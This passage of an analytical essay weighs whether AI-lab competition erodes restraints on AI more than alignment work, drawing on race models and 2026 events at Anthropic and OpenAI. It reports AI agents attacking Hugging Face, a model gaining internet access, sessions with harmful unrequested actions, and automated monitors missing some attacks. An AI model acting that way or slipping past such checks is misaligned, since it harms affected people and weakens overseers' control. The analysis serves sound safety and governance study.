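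The economist Robin Hanson doubted that there would be a first mover of this kind. In June 2011 he debated Yudkowsky on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson added that the result probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such debates. Yudkowsky kept to the local strategy. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem, and summed up his institute's mission as "just go do it".

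### Whether a careful project can be first

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that the careful project was unlikely to build the first AGI. He was commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay about Yudkowsky's decision not to build an AGI before he understood how to make it Friendly. Legg thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He also expected Friendliness research to miss important things if it wasn't based on a concrete AGI design.

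If Legg was right, the local strategy fails on its own terms, because a Friendly AGI that comes second makes no difference when only the first AGI matters. Legg accepted that the first one was probably decisive, but he concluded that people should make it as safe as possible in the time available. He would rather somebody switched on a machine that would probably kill everyone than one that almost certainly would.

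Yudkowsky replied that research on Friendliness is AGI research with a large share of possible designs ruled out as unstable, rather than work on a module that developers add to a finished AGI. If so, some alignment work isn't extra work, because any builder would have to do it. This doesn't fully answer Legg, since a team that has ruled out most designs will usually need longer to find one that works than a team that will consider all of them.

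Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in getting somewhere faster unless the plan leads to a good outcome. That is a good reply to anyone who wants to drop work on Friendliness altogether, but Legg only wanted to do less of it. A later reader suggested that if one team finished the theory of Friendliness while another finished an AGI, they might be able to combine the two. But the second team would have to wait while it adopted the theory, and it would have little reason to wait if a third team was close behind.

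A commenter called Yvain turned the disagreement into a question of when to stop. A project that takes Friendliness seriously should keep researching it until the last moment at which it can still beat its competitors. To see what this involves, take a project that would have a 90 percent chance of finishing first if it hurried, and a 20 percent chance that its system was aligned. Each month of further alignment research adds 2 percentage points to the second figure and subtracts 3 from the first. If no rival would build an aligned system, the chance of a good outcome after *m* months is

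(0.9 − 0.03*m*)(0.2 + 0.02*m*).

The chance of winning with an aligned system starts at 18 percent, peaks at 24 percent after ten months of alignment research, and falls to zero after 30, when a rival is certain to have won. The best policy is therefore to launch after ten months, when the system has only a 40 percent chance of being aligned. A project that insisted on certainty would need 40 months and would never win. The figures are invented, but some such compromise is unavoidable whenever alignment research uses up a project's lead.

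So even if only the first project has to be aligned, competition still limits how aligned it can be. Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, agreed that it can make sense to drop some precautions because a rival is more reckless. But he warned that people go wrong when they apply this reasoning in a biased way, which is easy for anyone who already wants to win.

### Winning with a restrained system

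The reply does not require the winner to have an unrestrained AI. Karnofsky (2012), who doubted the value of work on Friendliness, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that an AGI used as a tool might help so much with the theory of Friendliness that it would make all earlier work on it moot. People could see the tool's reasoning and safely test any set of goals before giving them to an agent. He also suggested that the first team with a tool AI could use it to prevent others from building dangerous AGIs.

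The team might, for example, ask its tool how to detect a hidden data centre and pass the method to the police. If this worked, the restraint on the tool would have to survive competition only until the team had stopped its rivals from building agents, even if they still wanted to. Yudkowsky's argument against capped AIs doesn't rule this out, because he said that capped AIs make no difference *if* they can't prevent people from building uncapped ones.

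The winning team would have to keep its own tool restrained afterwards. It might grow careless or impatient, but it would have no competitors, so it could keep even a very inconvenient restraint without losing its lead. Only one organisation would have to keep the restraint, which removes most of the difference in the example of the ten developers.

Alignment may still have an advantage in speed. An aligned agent could stop rival projects by itself, while a tool can only advise people, who might take months to pass a law or inspect a building. If Gwern is right that agents also learn better than tools, a team that insists on building a tool might not finish first.

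But a mistake in an agent's goals is much harder to correct than a mistake in a tool's advice. Karnofsky imagined a team with an apparently airtight argument that its AGI was Friendly, and supposed that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent if the team then let the AGI reshape the world. He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure, but his main reason was that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results.

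Whichever plan the leader chooses, the delay it causes has to be shorter than the leader's head start. A team with a six-month lead has time to work through a tool if that takes four months longer than using an agent, but it doesn't have time for nine months of alignment work. If the tool added nine months and alignment took four, the team should align an agent. We can't infer which delay is longer from the fact that one project is first.

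### *Racing to the precipice*

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which examines how far each team would skimp on safety to finish first.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if *e* = 0, it considers a rival's success as good as its own.

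When μ is large, teams differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes the winner, but a team can gain a lot by taking risks when μ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own, and all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is better than letting a rival win by *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), which equals *se*. On the other hand, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so

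*s* = μ/(*en*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half. With five teams, each chooses one fifth.

When all teams know all capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. Call it Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by going just below *s* − Δ. The runner-up would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. It stops finding this worthwhile when the leader's safety is down to

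*s* = Δ/*e*,

again with a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster.

This table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
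| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column, but they can make it safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

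Information also makes the race more dangerous. Teams that don't know their own strength can't tell when they are weak or when a rival is close, so they have less reason to gamble. But Gan reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's recent model of two firms facing a shared risk of disaster, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. A likely explanation is that a firm can't respond to a slowdown by its rival if it can't see it.

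Arguments about AI races often start from this model, but it can't help decide between goals and restraints because it has only one variable for safety, *s*. A higher *s* could stand for a year of alignment work or for a rule that a person must approve every action, and in both cases a unit of safety lowers the team's score by exactly one unit. Armstrong and colleagues therefore assume that competition affects the two precautions equally, so their results aren't evidence that it does.

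The race also ends when somebody builds the first AI, so a restraint never has to last longer than alignment work. To test the reply, a model would need separate variables for the two precautions, values for how much each one sets a project back in the race, and an account of what happens after the first AI. Those values would be the same *a* and *r* that nobody has measured well.

Newer models mostly have the same limitation. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each of two countries chooses a single safety level, which is 1 for a moratorium and 0.85 for a race. In one version of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player chooses to be always safe or always unsafe. If an unsafe player has less than a 51.5 percent chance of losing everything in a disaster, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Above 92.1 percent, the only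 equilibrium is for both to be safe, and between the two figures either outcome is stable. The result is the same whether the safe player has aligned its system or locked it up.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) distinguishes alignment work from restraints on AI. It warns that a race would leave less time and money for alignment and could encourage programmers to loosen restraints. It does not estimate which effect would be larger.

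### The gap between leading developers in 2026

No company had a large and lasting lead in public models during 2026. One common measure is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of programming, science and other skills into a single score. In January, the news site The Decoder reported a near-tie on the index, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 just ahead of models from Anthropic and Google. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60, three points ahead of its closest rivals from Anthropic and Google, according to *The AI Landscape* (Jordamøn, 2026).

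According to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and said it ranked first with 59. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out about two weeks later, on 9 November, and took first place with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from all three companies in a ten-day span that month. In *एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) counted 44 models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 by 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks.

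These scores are a rough guide to who is ahead. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes its tests, and its January revision lowered the top scores from 73 to 50, so scores from different months may not be comparable. The ranking also depends on the task. Anthropic's own figures, which TecAdmin quotes, put Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on one test of automation, by 53.9 percent to 51.4 percent. A company could also have a much better model that it hasn't released. Still, if any company had a year's lead, the others probably wouldn't keep retaking first place.

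A lead of weeks is far too short to cover the delay Yudkowsky predicted in 2017, which was at least six months for a one-year project. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know they are nearly tied take almost no safety precautions. Real companies have other reasons to work on alignment, such as pleasing customers, so the model is too pessimistic about them. But it suggests that today's leader has little time to spend on precautions that only prevent a catastrophe.

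A short lead could still become decisive if AI starts to speed up its own development. Gan models an 18-month takeoff from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. On Gan's scale of capability, the first half takes about 15 months and the second half only three. A company three months behind would be just halfway when the leader finished. The scenario is an assumption, not a forecast, but it shows how companies that look nearly equal today could end up far apart in capability.

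Gan's figures also give an estimate of how much computing power a lead would let a company move to safety research. A company that cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power finishes only about four months later, at 22.1 months instead of 18, because its total computing power keeps growing and research has diminishing returns. By the same formula, a three-week lead would offset the delay from cutting capability research from 50 to 44 percent. Companies in the scenario start with 5 percent of their computing power on safety research, so moving the other six points there would more than double it.

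That is better news for alignment than the comparison with Yudkowsky's six months suggests, if alignment work is limited mainly by computing power. If it is limited by the time people need to understand results or a long experiment needs to finish, more computing power doesn't lengthen the three weeks. The leader could also use those weeks for restraints instead, by having people take longer to check the system's work before it acts.

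Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the takeoff, when the leader would most want to slow down and its rivals would have most to gain by catching up. *Triple Risk* similarly argues that even responsible government officials may cut corners and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they believe that the winner of a race will gain a decisive advantage. So the belief that only the first project matters gives every project a stronger reason to skip the alignment work that the first one needs.

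## What developers and users have done since 2023

If competition erodes restraints but not alignment work, companies in a close race should have loosened the limits on their AI systems while continuing to work on the systems' goals. If the symmetry objection is right and competition erodes both, both should have weakened. Companies rich enough to pay for both might have kept both.

A change counts as evidence only if competition helped cause it. Even a company with no rivals might drop a restraint because the restraint never worked, or cut alignment research after its managers quarreled.

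Some precautions are also hard to classify as restraints or alignment work. A pause in training gives a company time to work on either. Guarding a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, prevents theft but doesn't limit what the AI does. Filters that block answers about weapons do count as restraints, because they work from outside the model.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

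Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the public commitment in the company's 2023 policy not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptably low. That commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The policy cites a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the pledge because of competition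 it expected.

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. First, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. That is close to a promise to bear costs up to the tolerance, *t*, so a company only weeks ahead of its rivals would have to delay very little. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can do so.

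Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on competitors. In it, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better precaution if it could do so at a similar or lower cost, though it does not necessarily promise a delay.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed competition, an anti-regulatory political climate and tests that could not show whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The old policy would also have required some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had called its highest standard for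 protecting model weights "currently not possible".

A developer with no rivals would have faced the same unclear tests and the same impossible standard, but it could have waited until the tests improved. Competition makes waiting much harder. Anthropic put more weight on competition in its statements to the press. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls that explanation oversimplified but not wrong, which seems fair.

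It is less clear that Anthropic loosened any restraint. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. These include the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic switched on in May 2025. The company says it implemented them "at reasonable costs", so *r* ≤ *t* for those filters at least.

The old pledge covered AI systems' goals as well as restraints on them. For AI that could automate AI research, version 3.0 recommends that developers monitor their systems, restrict what insiders can do with them, and make a strong argument that the systems have not acquired dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot on its own guarantee the safety of such advanced AI. It gave this reason for withdrawing its guarantee on both goals and restraints, as we would expect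 if the symmetry objection is right.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the pledge had been. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that people could easily believe the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, even if the policy did not require it. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification doesn't replace the pledge.

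### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks and prepares for dangerous AI abilities, such as help with biological weapons. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first have to do four things:

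- confirm rigorously that the risks in the world had changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds. Once a rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little danger, because anyone who wants the help can already get it. The last condition is harder to meet if it means that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival. Even then, the least careful company determines how far OpenAI may lower its protections. If a rival's protections fell from 8 to 3 on some scale, OpenAI could move from 9 to 4 and still be more protective.

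This is the clearest case in which competition is the stated cause, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. But the clause only permits OpenAI to lower its requirements. OpenAI would have to announce publicly that it was using the clause, and its main statement on its safeguards in August 2026 describes requirements it was raising. The clause also applies to requirements in general, so it gives alignment no special protection.

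The same month, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews would harm both restraints and alignment work, since a developer needs time to find out whether a restraint holds and whether a model behaves well.

### Users who stop checking

The best figures on restraints come from users. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally required users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in an isolated environment, which took effort to maintain, or by turning them all off.

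Anthropic's study of how people supervise agents, reprinted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users increasingly let Claude Code run without manual approval. The study suggests that they came to trust it gradually and that some preferred more independence once they knew what it could do.

By the summer of 2026, many people had more or less stopped relying on Claude Code's permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of them. They could be more demanding about plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which control the computer directly.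 Almost half of the people who used the command-line version had written a rule automatically allowing some commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic then removed the human step by default. From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans ran in "auto mode", in which a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps too, with business customers to follow later. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

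Auto mode users at companies that adopted it completed about 25 percent more pull requests, which are finished pieces of code submitted for review. If the whole difference came from removing the prompts, human approval had a restraint cost of

*r* = 1 − 1/1.25 = 20 percent.

The true figure is probably lower, because the heaviest users of a programming agent are also the likeliest to adopt a new setting.

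Users loosened this restraint much as the loosening argument predicts, but competition explains only part of it. A hobbyist with no rivals also gets tired of approving prompts. A professional programmer may feel more pressure, since colleagues who skip the prompts finish sooner. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to offer automatic review, because OpenAI's rival product, Codex, offered it too. Anthropic's stated reasons were that users disliked the interruptions and that the automated check was safer.

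The evidence for the safety claim is fairly strong. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a programming exercise and, in one approval prompt, showed them a clearly dangerous command that could do no real harm. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers stopped only six commands that the automated check would have allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent while still interrupting people all day.

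The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and people might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own files. But records of real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The users in the two groups may have differed in other ways, and Anthropic was evaluating a feature it wanted people to use.

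The developer replaced a burdensome restraint with a less burdensome one that caught far more in these tests. Users would tolerate the substitute, which is what Sotala and Yampolskiy had hoped developers would achieve with ready-made confinement software. The loosening argument does not account for such replacements, because it rests on the assumption that restraints can only become weaker. The new check still allowed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In adversarial tests with Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates AI systems, it missed 7 percent of attacks even after improvements.

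### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI accepted restraints that slowed it down considerably. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

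OpenAI used the time partly to tighten restraints. It required stronger isolation for programs written by its models, cut off more of its systems from the internet, and extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which its more capable models used tools. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI said the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

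The monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it covered. If those models accounted for half of a company's computing, monitoring would add 10 percent to the total, an overhead of the size Leike thought might be prohibitive in a product. But much of the monitoring applies to training and testing, where it slows research or makes it more expensive, and customers don't see it directly.

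Rivals did not all stop at once. On 19 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Anthropic announced a delay to its own next model on 30 November.

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that OpenAI had first used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its defences and fixed those they found.

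In a statement of 30 November, summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

These decisions count against a simple version of the loosening argument, in which nobody in a close race adds a burdensome restraint, but they don't refute a more careful version. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, which a company can survive if its rivals are a few months behind or are slowing down too. The incidents probably also made OpenAI more willing to accept delays. Customers and regulators forgive a delay more readily than a second public failure, and a company that carries on regardless risks losing the support of both groups.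 OpenAI may also have changed its mind about the danger itself. The new isolation and monitoring will be a better test than the pauses, because OpenAI has to keep putting resources into them after public attention has moved elsewhere.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment

OpenAI made the best-known promise about alignment work in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was to work out how to align AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over the next four years.

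In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other research groups. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. When he left, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

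Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the commitment would have been smaller than it sounded, because the 20 percent applied only to the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year after that, it would have had 27 times as much by mid-2026, and the promised amount would have been about 0.7 percent of the total.

Competition is a likely cause, though OpenAI never said so. Processors were scarce, and those used for research on future systems could not train the next product or serve customers. But OpenAI had also been through a bitter internal conflict. Sutskever had helped the board remove Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. After that, OpenAI might well have broken up the team even if it had no competitors.

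The episode is still the strongest direct evidence that competition can erode alignment work too. It also fits the view that commercial demand supports only some of that work. OpenAI had willingly paid for the alignment that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT because customers noticed the improvement at once, but nobody was yet buying methods for controlling a superintelligence.

Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead alignment research there, so the field lost less than OpenAI did. But if one badly aligned system is enough for a disaster, OpenAI's loss of researchers still matters a great deal, because the company went on building some of the most powerful models.

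### More alignment work in 2026

Two years later, OpenAI was increasing its alignment work. In its August statement, the company said it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, not just at the end. For its most capable models, it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages. It was also improving the systems that reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour more reliably, and training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations.

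The August pause also showed that restraints can delay alignment research. Jobs that did not meet the new security standard, including safety research, had to wait. Secure computing was scarce, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to it first, which is nearly the reverse of what the Superalignment team had experienced.

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 is harder to explain commercially than OpenAI's response to its public failure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Amodei said the delay was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

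Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that make its models more capable. It was now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it by waiting six weeks.

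Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that fell short of its standards and restricted its own staff's use of another. The company planned to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build more powerful ones. That wait is a restraint, but it also supports alignment work because it is meant to give researchers time to examine the model.

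Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because pausing alone might only help less careful rivals. The delay is consistent with the new policy, which leaves Anthropic free to stop when it wishes, but it shows that the company could accept a disadvantage that it was no longer willing to commit to in advance.

Anthropic could also delay more easily than usual. Three weeks before the announcement, it had released Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI had already paused its own training twice. The delay also had political value, since Amodei used the same essay to call for laws on the pace of AI development, and a company that has slowed down is more persuasive when it asks others to do so. These circumstances don't show that the safety reasons were insincere, but they do mean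 that the delay came, by choice or by chance, when it put Anthropic at relatively little disadvantage.

Outsiders may soon be able to judge more of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations would evaluate its safeguards and the alignment of its models from inside the company. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers. Buyers find it harder to check a system's goals than a restraint on it, and such assessments will help with that if they work.

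In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give them the same access as employees. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the programme partly to political pressure. California had just sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture put growth and fast development ahead of safety.

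### Restraints and alignment moved together

In this table, "weaker" and "stronger" describe the direction of each change, and the last column is a judgement about causes.

| Date | Decision | Restraints | Alignment work | Part played by competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment | No clear change | Weaker | Likely, alongside internal conflict |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause on rivals | Weaker promise | Weaker promise | Stated cause |
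| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Weaker promise | Weaker promise | Stated cause, alongside politics and unclear tests |
| August 2026 | Claude Code stops asking for approval by default | Human check weaker, automated check stronger | No clear change | Possible, but fatigue explains much of it |
| August–October 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and adds safeguards | Stronger | Stronger | Made the decision more expensive |
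| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | Stronger | Stronger | Made the decision more expensive |

The loosening argument holds only if companies drop restraints while keeping up alignment work. No developer in the table clearly did this. The change to Claude Code comes closest, but Anthropic replaced human approval with another restraint and did not rely on the model's goals alone.

Most of the decisions affected both precautions in the same direction. The companies weakened their promises before the summer of 2026, when they expected rivals to press ahead, and strengthened their practice after serious incidents. A change in tolerance would produce this pattern even if *r* and *a* differed. For example, if *r* = 12 and *a* = 14, a company with a tolerance of *t* = 10 can adopt neither precaution. If a scandal makes customers more patient and slows its rivals, raising *t* to 30,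 the company can adopt both together.

That explanation favours the symmetry objection only modestly. Some of the agreement between the two columns is automatic, because a single decision to pause or to drop a pledge covers both restraints and alignment. Cases in which a company had to choose between the two would be more informative. The dissolution of Superalignment is the only case here in which alignment work clearly lost out on resources, and it lost out to products rather than restraints.

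Promises are also a poor guide to practice, because companies sometimes do less than they promised and sometimes more. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power and reportedly delivered far less. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause and then delayed a model anyway. A company that expects the race to get worse has reason to avoid binding itself, whatever it does in the meantime, so the weaker promises may reflect what developers fear more than how much restraint they can exercise today.

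### Missing figures

Companies publish very little about what they spend on alignment. OpenAI's 20 percent figure from 2023 was a promise, and its 20 percent figure from 2026 is the overhead of monitoring, which is a restraint. Anthropic has said how many people it moved but not what share of its technical staff that was. A hundred people would be 10 percent of a staff of 1,000 but only about 3 percent of a staff of 3,000. The people Anthropic moved went to several kinds of safety work, so the number who joined alignment research could be much smaller.

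The published costs don't allow a comparison of *a* with *r* either. Anthropic used its six weeks to improve both the protection of its model weights and alignment, and nobody outside the company knows how long it would have waited for alignment alone. OpenAI's pauses also combined alignment work with isolation and monitoring, and the company has not published the total cost or the cost of each part.

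Nearly all the evidence comes from two American companies that publish safety policies and explain their decisions in long essays, and they are not a fair sample of the developers who might cause a disaster. Other companies can drop unannounced restraints without telling the public, and those that never had an alignment team have none to dissolve. The least is known about the least careful developers, but both the loosening argument and the symmetry objection depend on what those developers do.

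## What people conclude if they accept the objection

People who accept that competition erodes both alignment work and restraints on AI draw different conclusions. Some want to change the competition so that every developer has to bear the cost of safety. Others would use both alignment work and restraints in case one fails. Pessimists expect competition to eliminate both, and a fourth group doubts that it is severe enough to eliminate either.

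### Make every developer bear the cost

If every rival has to take a precaution, none of them falls behind by taking it. Hibbard wanted regulation as early as 2003, and by 2026 many people at AI companies were asking governments to help them slow down.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this across the field (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that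 they did not ask for a pause.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, though all would prefer to stop together. On this view, any company that slowed down alone would be worse off.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a more detailed proposal that September. He wrote that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, and that companies need adequate time "to align and safeguard their models". His plan had three steps:

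- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei said the second step would need government support because some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

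Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now expects that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In the terms used here, he wants to raise *t* for everyone and would use much of the gain for alignment.

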